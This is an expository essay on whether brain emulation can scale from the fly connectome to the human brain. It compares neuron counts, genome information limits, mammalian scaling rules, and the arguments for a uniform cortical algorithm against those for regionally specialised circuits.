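# Scaling brain emulation from small nervous systems to the human brain: neuron number against regional specialisation

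## What is scaled up, and from which brains

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and build a computer model that works the same way. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. The largest brain that researchers have mapped completely is that of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a computer model of that wiring.

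A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a little over 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Some people think emulating it is more or less the same job repeated that many times, because the fly shows that the technique is starting to work and what remains is mostly a matter of more microscopes and more computers. Others think the parts of a human brain differ so much in cell types, wiring, learning rules and function (regional specialisation) that multiplying a neuron count is not a useful way to measure the job. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly, probably in large part, because they are multiplying different things.

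### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the term "emulation" from computer science, where a program emulates a machine by reproducing its low-level operations. They use it for a model that mimics a system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, and use "simulation" for one that mimics the system's outward results.

A footnote defines simulation and emulation strictly. The original system has state *x*, input *I* and output *O*, where *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own state *X* and functions *F* and *G*, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same function as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules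 out a model whose outputs match only because *G* was cleverly chosen.

The strict version is hard to apply to brains because chaotic systems diverge from any copy that starts even slightly off, and three neurons are enough to produce chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors must stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its activity looks like activity the original brain could have had.

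*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds too little information to specify the writer's brain.

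In a more recent example, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games in September 2026, after the release of a second map of a fly's wiring. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demos whose source was available and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". It found that most of them lack a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber model had overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input.

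Both definitions require someone to choose a suitable level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow that the right level may differ between parts of one system. They give the example of emulating a computer, where the result of a sum can be reproduced without copying the original machine's internal steps, but an analogue video effect may need a detailed model of the electronics. If brains are like that, a level of detail that works in one region can fail in another. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the choice into seven scales, which include the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, cell types, plasticity (how connections change with use) and neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave). A model that scores high enough on these is a candidate emulation, but only a comparison with the living brain can show whether it is faithful.

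A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading. Electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors sit across from it, or which ion channels a neuron has. Those properties determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires, so a modeller must get them from other sources or guess.

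### Five nervous systems

Most work relevant to emulation is on five animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the newest fly map and the count for the female fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume | Complete connectome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses, plus 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Yes, from several individuals |
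| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | no whole-brain figure | 0.08 mm³ | No; whole-brain scans exist, but proofreading was unfinished in September 2025 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | more than 50 million | 0.04 mm³ | Yes: a female brain (2024), a male brain with nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | no whole-brain figure; 523 million in 1 mm³ of cortex | 420–460 mm³ | No; the largest dense map covers 0.2% of the brain |
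| Human | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | No; the largest sample covers 0.00007% of the brain |

The male fly map is the largest finished connectome of any animal. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 cell types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Each type has about fourteen neurons on average, so even the small brain from which scaling starts has many different kinds of neuron.

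The human sample in the table is a block of about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed from a patient during epilepsy surgery. Software found roughly 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully proofread 104 of them when the data were first released.

The table also shows that 600,000 is only one of several possible multipliers. A human brain has between 2 million and 20 million times as many synapses as a fly's, and about 30 million times the volume. Volume is the relevant measure for scanning. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a fly brain would fill about 80 terabytes and images of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, again a factor of around 30 million.

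Nor is "a neuron" a constant unit from one row to the next. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds around 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, and about ten times as many synapses. (The comparison is rough. Different software detected the synapses in the two cases, and many of those in the mouse block belong to fibres that enter from outside it.)

### Where the 86 billion neurons are

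The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded, layered outer sheet of the brain. It does much of the processing for perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. The cerebellum, under the back of the cortex, fine-tunes the timing and accuracy of movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking. The thalamus, near the centre of the brain, relays sensory signals to the cortex and other signals between cortical areas. The basal ganglia, a group of structures around the thalamus, help select actions and learn from reward. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature, sleep and hormone release. The brainstem connects these structures to the spinal cord and maintains breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness.

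The neurons are distributed very unevenly among these parts. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cortex. The rest of the brain, including the thalamus, basal ganglia, hypothalamus and brainstem, has fewer than one billion in total.

These numbers come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory developed and that she describes in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Researchers cut a brain into anatomical regions and grind up each region until its cells break open and release their nuclei into liquid. Since each cell has one nucleus, they can calculate the number of cells in the region by counting the nuclei in small samples of the well-stirred suspension and multiplying up. A stain that marks only neuronal nuclei separates neurons from the rest. Textbooks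 had commonly given 100 billion neurons for the human brain and ten to fifty times as many glia (the brain's supporting cells), but Herculano-Houzel could find no study behind either figure. The new count was 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells.

Dissolving a brain region is a good way to count its cells, but it destroys the information about their shape, type, connections and position. A tiny cerebellar cell and a large cortical one each add one to the total. The smaller structures have no separate entries above because the method gives one total per dissolved region, and the human study used only three regions: cortex, cerebellum and "rest of brain".

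Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents. Because the human brain's neurons are split so unevenly between regions, a model of only the complete cortex and cerebellum would include about 99% of them. It would qualify without a thalamus, basal ganglia, hypothalamus or brainstem, and so without the parts that keep a person awake and breathing. A neuron threshold is a reasonable shorthand for the worm or the fly, but for the human brain it allows a model to leave out the structures that people who stress specialisation worry about.

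### Method, cost and capacity

"It scales" can mean three quite different things here, and people often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

**Scaling a method** means inferring that techniques which emulate a small brain will also emulate a large one, given more scanning and computing. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, propose to learn how a brain's structure determines its activity in worms, fish and flies, and then to apply those findings to the connectomes of mammals. The approach rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that an emulator needs low-level data and the local rules by which neurons change state, but not an understanding of the whole brain.

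This plan already differs from repeating the fly work on a larger brain. Researchers can record about half of the worm's neurons at once, and about 80% of the larval fish's. In the mouse, the record is around a million neurons out of 70 million, and because tissue scatters light, cellular detail fades below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. From the mouse upwards, modellers therefore can't record the whole brain and fit the model to that recording, and have to use rules learned in smaller animals instead. This could well work for mammalian regions that follow rules also found in a fly or a fish, but for other regions modellers will have only partial recordings and slices of tissue to learn from.

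**Scaling a computing requirement** means inferring what a whole brain needs from what one part, or one small brain, needs. For example, one estimate for a model mouse neuron is 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. Multiplying that by the number of neurons in a mouse gives around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations per second, for the animal.

Labour can be estimated with the same arithmetic. If 166,700 fly neurons took 44 years, then 86 billion human neurons would take about 23 million years. But human neurons take longer to check. Proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron for the female fly brain and more than three and a half hours per neuron for the block of human cortex, which suggests the estimate is perhaps ten times too low. Meanwhile, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish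 projects, largely because software took over most of the tracing, so 23 million years may instead be far too high. A cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is still of some use, whereas an emulation that lacks a rule some region depends on is not.

**Scaling a capacity** means inferring intelligence, consciousness or moral weight from the number of neurons. For example, Herculano-Houzel suggests that humans may be more intelligent than other species simply because the human brain has so many neurons. This could be true even if brain emulation were impossible.

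Regional specialisation can undermine any one of these inferences without affecting the others. The cerebellum holds four-fifths of human neurons, so if they need much less computing than cortical neurons, an estimate that applied the cortical figure throughout would be far too high, but the method would still work. If the hypothalamus depends on chemical signals that no electron microscope can show, the method would fail in that region, and the resulting model might never get hungry or sleepy. The total computing required might hardly change, though, because the hypothalamus has so few neurons. If cerebellar neurons contribute little to intelligence, a ranking of animals by total neuron count would lose most of its meaning, but the work of scanning and modelling the cerebellum would not change.

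## The case that scale is the main variable

People who treat scale as the main variable think that a large brain consists of a few circuit designs, each repeated many times, and that patches of tissue come to differ mostly because they learn different things. They don't claim that a human brain is just a fly's brain with more neurons. On their view, an emulator would need a fairly short list of cell models and learning rules. Once those worked, the remaining task would be to scale up the emulation.

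The arguments come from genetics, comparative anatomy and machine learning. Most of the people who made them were addressing other questions, such as how brains evolved or how soon machines will think, so applying each argument to emulation takes some care.

### What a genome has room for

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the genome argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He wrote that insect nervous systems seem to be hardwired from birth, with each neuron having its own predetermined links. A genome of a few hundred million bits is big enough to list the links of a hundred thousand neurons. Humans have a million times as many neurons but "only a few billion bits of genome". Moravec concluded that the human brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning trims into shape.

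Newer maps and genome sequences make the calculation easy to repeat. A DNA base is one of four letters, so it carries 2 bits. Listing a connection takes log₂*N* bits to identify its target among *N* neurons, or about 17 bits for a fly and 36 for a human. *Genetic variation in recalcitrant repetitive regions of the Drosophila melanogaster genome* uses an estimate of 175 million bases for the fly, and *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives 3.05 billion for a human. The fly's brain has 2.7 million connections according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, which counts all the synapses from one neuron to another as one connection and leaves out the weakest. For the worm, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) allows one bit for each of the 302 × 302 possible pairs of neurons.

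| Nervous system | Capacity of the genome | Bits needed to list the connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 200 million bits | 90,000 | about 2,000 times more than enough |
| Fruit fly | 350 million bits | 46 million | about 8 times more than enough |
| Human | 6.1 billion bits | 3.6–36 quadrillion | too small by a factor of 600,000 to 6 million |

Moravec was right about insects, but only by a small margin. Listing all 50 million of the fly's synapses would take about 850 million bits, more than twice what its genome holds, and that genome also has to code for the rest of the fly. For humans, the shortfall is so large that such details hardly matter. From fly to human, the genome's capacity grows about 17-fold, while the list of connections grows nearly 80 million-fold, even on the lowest count of human synapses.

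The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than the wiring itself. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), which gets almost the same total for the human brain, gives a simple example of such a rule. If each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, the result is a grid, which can be any size. The rule is the same length for a billion neurons as for a thousand. Human brains can't have become so much bigger than mouse brains through a proportional increase in instructions, which is a good reason to expect a lot of repetition.

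The human genome, at a few billion bits, is far too small to specify a hundred trillion connections separately, but its size is a much weaker reason to expect uniformity across brain regions. A complete connection list for a fly brain takes about 46 million bits, so the genome has room for the lists of about 130 different fly brains. Less than that is available for the human brain, because genes also have to specify every other organ and the basic machinery of cells, but wiring rules are far shorter than lists. The genome therefore probably has plenty of room to specify several hundred regions, each with its own cell types and rules.

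Moravec's further inference from regular structure to learning is weaker still. Zador accepts the same arithmetic but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that most animal behaviour is innate and that evolution has compressed it into wiring rules. In one of his examples, two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

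Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short genome could carry a specific skill. They alternated between training an artificial network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits and training a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate those strengths from binary labels attached to each pair of artificial neurons. One such genome, 322 times smaller than the network it described, produced a network that recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training. Shuffling the generated strengths reduced accuracy to chance, so the genome had captured specific wiring, not just a good mix of strong and weak connections. The benefit did not extend to sorting pictures of clothing, which a network that started from the digit genome learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections.

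Accuracy in the experiment had already dropped to 79% with a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network. A human brain would need far more compression, because the human genome is at least 600,000 times too small to list the brain's wiring. Still, the experiment shows that a genome too short to list the wiring doesn't necessarily mean the skill was learned.

Evidence from embryos supports the same conclusion. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024) reports that working circuits formed even when experimenters blocked all neuronal firing during development. It also cites earlier work in which mouse embryos that could not release transmitter at any synapse grew brains with normal anatomy, down to the finest structure. Learning after birth could still do a great deal, but it starts with a brain that already has a fair amount of structure.

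Some of the missing information may come from chance rather than genes or experience, since a wiring rule can leave open which of several suitable neurons a fibre reaches. Whether learning or chance supplied them, these details exist only in the individual brain, so an emulation project has to scan that brain to get them. The genome argument offers hope that there are fewer rules to discover, but it doesn't reduce the amount of tissue to image.

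Moravec's argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants to start from the fly, because it depends on insects and humans being built in different ways. The mouse belongs with humans here, since listing the 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of its cortex would take about 14 billion bits, more than twice the capacity of the human genome. The argument therefore doesn't support the 2026 claim that the step from fly to mouse is one "of scale, not of kind". That claim is better supported for the step from mouse to human, because Zador, who stresses innate behaviour, sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new neurobiological principle that mouse brains lack.

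### A primate brain of the expected size

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose counting method produced the figure of 86 billion neurons, describes the human brain as a scaled-up *primate* brain in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*. Mouse and human brains may share their principles, but she found that the human brain is not an enlarged mouse brain.

Biologists had long treated the human brain as an oddity, about seven times larger than they would expect for a mammal of our body size. Herculano-Houzel compared brains by neuron count instead. She found that within each order of mammals, brain mass *M* follows a power law, *M* = *cN*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of neurons and the exponent *a* depends on the order. An exponent of 1 means a brain with ten times the neurons weighs ten times as much. A larger exponent means the neurons get bigger on average, with longer and thicker branches, as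 their number grows.

Her chapter gives exponents for rodents, primates and insectivores (shrews, moles and their relatives). *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* adds the group that includes elephants and hyraxes, and gives more exact figures for rodents and insectivores. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* adds hoofed animals such as pigs and antelopes.

| Group | Exponent for the whole brain | Increase in brain mass for ten times the neurons |
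|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits | 1.50 | 32-fold |
| Afrotherians | 1.45 | 28-fold |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | 1.37 | 24-fold |
| Insectivores | 1.02 | 10-fold |
| Primates | about 1.0 | 10-fold |

By the rodent rule, a brain of 1.5 kilograms, the weight of a large human brain, would have only 12 billion neurons, and a brain with 86 billion would weigh nearly 30 kilograms. Cell counts give no evidence that humans needed a new design, because the human brain closely fits the primate rule in its total number of neurons, their density in the cortex and cerebellum, and its ratio of about one other cell to each neuron.

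The meaning of "scaling up" depends on which brain design is being scaled. Rodent and primate brains scale very differently, mainly in the cortex and cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, analysed 41 species and found that cortical mass grows with neuron number with an exponent of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in all the other groups together. Extrapolating from mouse cortex to human cortex by neuron number alone would therefore predict much larger neurons than the human cortex has.

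The parts of a brain also scale differently. The human cortex has about 1,600 times as many neurons as the cortex of the smoky shrew, the smallest brain in the sample. The cerebellum has about 3,300 times as many, and the rest of the brain only 115 times as many. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think early mammals had about two neurons in the cortex and eight in the cerebellum for each neuron in the rest of the brain, compared with about 23 and 100 in humans. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send fibres into the white matter, where the long-distance connections run, grows only as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.84. A cortex with ten times the neurons therefore has about seven times the long-range fibres and does proportionally more of its work locally.

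The human figure of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) notes that it comes from only four male brains, which by ordinary statistics puts the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely could find no convincing explanation for the difference and warns against building scaling laws on such numbers. An error of a fifth would hardly change an exponent fitted to brains whose neuron counts differ a thousandfold. It matters more for deciding whether humans sit exactly on the primate line or a little below it.

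Cell counts make scaling from monkeys to humans more plausible than other kinds of scaling, though they can't show that a human cortex *works* like a big monkey cortex. A model that worked for a marmoset or a macaque would be more likely to extend to humans than one that worked for a mouse, and far more likely than one that worked for a fly, since none of the scaling rules covers insects.

### One learner, many copies

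In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex work on a common principle, and that the unit of computation is a column of cells running down through its layers. If so, the areas for vision, touch and language differ because they receive different signals. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes Mountcastle's larger unit, the hypercolumn, as a bundle of about 60,000 cells with a thousand times as many connections, most no longer than a couple of millimetres. The human cortex would have room for roughly a quarter of a million such bundles.

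Dean and colleagues at Google used this to explain how evolution could enlarge a cortex. An early period of cell division in the embryo sets the number of columns, and a later period is thought to set the number of neurons in each. A few more rounds of division would give an ape a much larger cortex without any new circuit design.

Some proponents of scale argue that more copies of a brain structure would bring new abilities, not just speed up old ones. They compare neuron counts to transistor counts, which track a chip's performance only because chip designs are modular and engineers can add more of each part. A computer can also handle nested problems by running one routine repeatedly and keeping its place in memory. Brains, they argue, can't do this in the usual way and must have a physical copy of the structure for each level. Extra copies would then allow deeper nesting, and with it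 longer chains of inference, clauses inside clauses, and thoughts about what other people think.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. Their evidence for a single algorithm comes from the primary sensory and motor areas, including experiments that reroute signals from the eye to cortex that normally serves another sense. They call it premature to generalise even to the areas just downstream. They also guess that humans differ from chimpanzees in language areas, visual perception and the prefrontal cortex (the front part, important for planning) in ways that a few more rounds of cell division can't explain. These exceptions include much of what people would most want an emulation to preserve.

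Jacob Cannell took the idea furthest in the essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), which argues against the theory of evolved modularity. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised that theory, which holds that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that natural selection shaped for separate problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Cannell argues that people learn all the significant programs, and that the innate part consists of the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits.

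Cannell's version of the genome argument is more useful for brain emulation than Moravec's. In a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, genes can specify each connection. In a larger brain, they have to specify whole modules, which then grow by repeating a simple pattern. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the complexity of a module's innate design from its size. If this is right, the primary visual cortex, with its hundreds of millions of neurons, might need no more rules than some much smaller nucleus. Less helpfully, the same reasoning implies that a tiny nucleus might need as many rules as the visual cortex.

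A reader of the essay objected that specialised regions sit in much the same places across people and even across species, that damage to one of them can cause a specific and lasting disability such as face blindness, and that many mammals behave in complex ways almost from birth. Cannell replied that the disabilities are consistent with both theories, since damaging tissue destroys whatever it has learned. This seems correct. Cannell's reply about newborns was that small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning and rely more on innate circuits, many of them in the brainstem and other old parts of the brain. Cannell added that removing the cortex affects a rabbit's movements much less than a primate's.

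That answer protects the theory by limiting it to the cortex and cerebellum, and places the complicated innate circuitry in the structures beneath them. Cannell could still say that nearly all of the brain's neurons belong to a general learner, but by this account many of the special-purpose circuits are in the remaining 1%.

Cannell's other main support was the success of artificial neural networks, which by 2015 had recently overtaken hand-built systems at recognising images and speech. Later progress has strengthened this argument. The large language models of 2026 mostly stack one block design dozens of times and learn the contents of each copy from data, and they hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems. Zador's 2019 judgement that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning is out of date. Repeated structure and a general learning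 rule can therefore produce very broad abilities, which many people doubted when Cannell wrote. This does not establish that brains get their abilities in the same way. The essay's critic noted that artificial networks used training methods with no clear counterpart in the brain and needed far more examples than a person does, which suggests that people start with more built in. A network that matches human outputs is also at best a simulation of a brain, not an emulation.

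### Concessions and possible refutations

Even the strongest form of the scaling view leaves a lot to biology. Cannell accepts that any practical learner needs good starting assumptions, that infants have some primitive sensory and motor programs, and that the brain must begin with some innate measure of good and bad, such as a liking for certain tastes, before experience can refine it. Cannell also divides the brain into at least six main subsystems with different jobs. Dean and colleagues assume that the cortex depends on circuits below it. None of them thinks that copying a single cortical column until the neuron count reached 86 billion would produce a person.

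Cannell suggests that the dispute depends on how powerful learning in the brain is. If a brain can reorganise itself widely to solve a new problem, its specialised circuits could be products of learning, but if it can only make small local adjustments, evolution must have supplied most of their complexity. Cannell adds that a failure to learn something wouldn't count against the theory that these circuits are learned, since the brain in question might be too small or have had too little time. This makes the theory rather hard to refute from behaviour alone.

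Experiments that remove the relevant experience are a better test. If a cortical area develops its normal specialised function in an animal that never had the chance to learn it, learning can't be the explanation. In a case Zador cites that comes close to this, monkeys raised without ever seeing a face preferred faces the first time they saw them. Cannell could accept this result, because the preference might depend on a simple circuit outside the cortex that directs attention to faces, while the cortex learns the rest. A fully formed face area in such a monkey would be much harder for Cannell to explain.

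The most direct test for emulation is to fit cell models and learning rules in one part of the cortex and use them unchanged in another, replacing only the inputs and the scanned wiring. If scale is the main variable, this should mostly work. If nearly every new area needed its own rules, the human brain would not be just a larger version of something already understood, even if the genome argument and the primate scaling rules were both sound.

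## The case that specialised regions cannot be multiplied, and the emulators' reply

Some researchers expect that each new part of the brain will need rules of its own, because evolution built the parts for different jobs. If they are right, a working model of a fly tells us little about a human. People usually make this objection in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The regions of a large brain differ in kind. They have different cell types, wiring, learning rules and functions.
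2. A small brain, or a single region of a large one, contains few of those kinds.
3. A method that works on one kind of tissue may fail on another, and the cost of modelling one kind may be a poor guide to the cost of another.
4. Therefore, nobody can show that a method will work for a whole human brain, or what it will cost, by taking a result from a small brain or a single region and multiplying by the number of neurons.

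The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only one way of making an estimate. It does not settle whether anyone can emulate a human brain or how much that would cost.

### What the premises have to mean

"Different in kind" can mean several things. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex do different jobs even if, as Mountcastle thought, they run one circuit on different inputs. Two regions may also contain the same sorts of neuron but connect them in different patterns. Or their neurons may follow different rules, so that the same incoming signals make them fire differently or change their synapses differently. A scan records whatever wiring a region has, and the region's job follows from its wiring, rules and inputs. A modeller therefore has to do new research only when the rules are new, so the objection works against emulation only if regions differ in their rules.

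Small brains can contain many kinds of neuron, and the male fly has 11,710 types. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, described the worm as a more extreme case in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He compared its 302 neurons to 302 brain regions, because nearly all of them are different and each does a rather sophisticated job alone. He added that they signal without spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses that most mammalian neurons use, though biologists have since found a few worm neurons that do spike. Koene thought the fly a much better stand-in for mammals, because it sees and walks on legs. The second premise therefore depends on how far the kinds of neuron in small brains overlap with those in the human brain. A fly brain has thousands of kinds of neuron but no neocortex, so researchers can't use it to test a model of any cortical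 cell directly.

The third premise is sound for methods but weaker for computing requirements. Suppose region *r* has *n*ᵣ neurons and each needs *c*ᵣ operations per second. The whole brain then needs the sum of *n*ᵣ*c*ᵣ over all regions. Anybody who knows how the regions differ can still calculate this sum, though using one value of *c* throughout would be a mistake. Anders Sandberg made roughly that complaint in 1998 about extrapolating from the retina.

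In a 2022 blog post comparing the brain with artificial networks, Beren Millidge estimated the brain's parameter count region by region, treating each synapse as one adjustable parameter. Millidge stresses that the brain consists of many "functionally specialized and architecturally distinct subunits", and pictures it as 10 to 15 semi-independent models inside a thin layer of more hardcoded circuits. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, the cortex has about 16 trillion parameters. The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons but only 0.5 to 1 trillion parameters, because most of its neurons have very few synapses. Millidge's total for the brain is 10 to 30 trillion, whereas multiplying all 86 billion neurons by 1,000 would give 86 trillion.

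So someone who takes specialisation seriously can still estimate a total, though Millidge allows for an error of a factor of 10 or even 100. However, Millidge describes the thin layer as having very few parameters but a lot of influence, because it sets goals according to the body's needs and controls attention and arousal. An emulation that got this layer's workings wrong might not do anything recognisable.

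### A list of cortical operations

The best-developed case for different rules within the cortex comes from *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Tom Dean, who was also the lead author of the 2012 paper on a single cortical algorithm. They pointed out that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. They suggested that the cortex may instead use a varied set of building blocks, each performing a different elementary computation.

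A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), includes a table of ten such computations. In the visual system, layers of cells might classify what the eye sees by detecting simple features and pooling them. In the prefrontal cortex, neurons connected in loops might hold an item in memory by keeping one another active. In language and motor areas, chains of neurons that trigger one another might produce events in the right order. Marcus and colleagues call the table a preliminary guess and commit only to the approach.

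Their longest example is variable binding, the temporary tying of a role to whatever fills it, as when a listener takes "dog" to be the subject of a sentence. They describe four possible mechanisms:

- Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex could serve as an address, which the basal ganglia use to open another part for storage.
- Each role could have its own physical register, with a network across many areas that carries symbols between registers.
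- Groups of neurons could represent "dog" and "subject" as long lists of numbers, and their connections could multiply the two lists.
- The neurons for the role and the neurons for its filler could fire in synchrony.

These would need quite different circuits, and nobody knew which of them, if any, the brain uses.

Marcus and colleagues also cite physical differences between cortical regions. One chemical class makes up about three-quarters of the inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex, while a different class is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help activity persist there.

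The suggestion from Marcus and colleagues that is hardest for an emulator to handle concerns what they call the "last mile" of wiring. Cells could have the same shape and sit in the same layer everywhere but carry different molecular tags. A cell with one tag might strengthen its synapses only with partners that carry a matching tag, while a cell with another tag might adjust its synapses according to activity. The two would look like the same type under a microscope that showed only shapes and connections, and a model that gave them the same learning rule would diverge from the original as soon as it began to learn. This was a hypothesis in 2014, when they said it was unknown whether such a code operates within local circuits.

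Ten computations is not very many, though. Marcus and colleagues call these building blocks reusable, compare them to a microprocessor's basic instructions, and expect two of the ten to be common to many areas. If the cortex uses a few dozen operations, an emulator will need more than one rule but far fewer than one per area. They are less encouraging about the step from other mammals to humans, where they suspect that evolution put old circuits to a new use, such as combining arbitrary symbols. They cite evidence that patterns of gene activity in the frontal lobe differ most strikingly in humans. That fits a new kind of computation, but also a change in growth, timing or metabolism.

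The older tradition of evolved modules, which Jacob Cannell attacked in his essay on the brain as a universal learner, starts from the problems that brains have to solve. *Modularity is the Bedrock of …* (2026) applies this argument to artificial intelligence. It argues that no universal problem solver exists, so a good learner needs built-in assumptions that suit its problem, and engineers should build specialised modules. But one learner may be good enough at the related problems that animals meet, even if no learner is best at every conceivable problem. Modules are also defined by their function, so a face module and a cheating-detection module could both consist of ordinary cortical neurons with different connections, in which case a scan would capture the difference.

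### Copying instead of multiplying

Emulators reply that they plan to scan every region as it is, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose, rather than multiply any of them. A model of the hypothalamus, for example, would come from a scan of a hypothalamus. The neuron count determines how much scanning and computing is needed, but it isn't used to work out what a region is like.

In their definition, a brain's next state is *f*(*I*, *x*). The scan supplies *x*, the current state of the system including its wiring, and neuroscience supplies *f*, the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Any difference between regions that is part of *x* needs no further research to discover. Nobody would have to find out which of the four binding mechanisms a brain uses, because a faithful copy would use the same one. Sandberg and Bostrom argue similarly that if synchronised activity binds concepts together,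 and it arises from the properties of neurons and their networks, then a correct model of those properties will produce the synchrony whether or not the modellers expected it.

Emulators of old games consoles work in the same way. Their programmers don't need to know the rules of any game, because every game runs on the same processor. But a few cartridges contained an extra chip, and programmers had to work out each of these chips separately before those games would run. The dispute about regional specialisation is largely about how many parts of the brain are like the extra chips and would also have to be worked out separately.

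Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind their reply, and three of them matter here.

**Non-organicism** is the claim that emulating a brain requires understanding its component parts and their interactions, but not the brain as a whole. If it is true, differences in function between regions are no obstacle.

**Scale separation** means that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brains, larger-scale events stop depending on finer details. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom, and programmers can ignore the currents inside a chip. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so accurate prediction requires simulating the smallest eddies. In the brain, Sandberg and Bostrom think the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple model of signal strength could replace the chemistry. They accept that whole brain emulation would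 be infeasible without a usable level. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so small events in the brain can have large effects.

**Component tractability** is the assumption that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Specialisation matters here because the assumption has to hold for every kind of part, and an excellent model of one kind of neuron may not help scientists model another.

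Emulators who find too many kinds of neuron to model separately could instead model ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. Neuron types differ partly because they use different mixtures of these channels. Sandberg and Bostrom report at least 143 genes in the family that contains the voltage-sensitive channels, with combinations and modifications adding perhaps ten times as many variants. Emulators could in principle build every type of neuron from one catalogue of channels, and much of it could come from small animals, since many channels in flies have close relatives in mammals.

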